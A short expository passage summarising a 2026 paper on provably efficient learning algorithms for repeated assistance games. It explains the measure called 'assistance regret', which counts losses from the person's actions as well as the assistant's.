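In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. In their version, the person can observe something about the world that the assistant cannot, and the assistant sees only the person's actions. They measure "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair achieves over many rounds and what the best joint plan, chosen in hindsight, would have achieved. Unlike the regret in earlier sections,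 this includes losses caused by the person's actions, since a better joint plan might require the person to act differently too.
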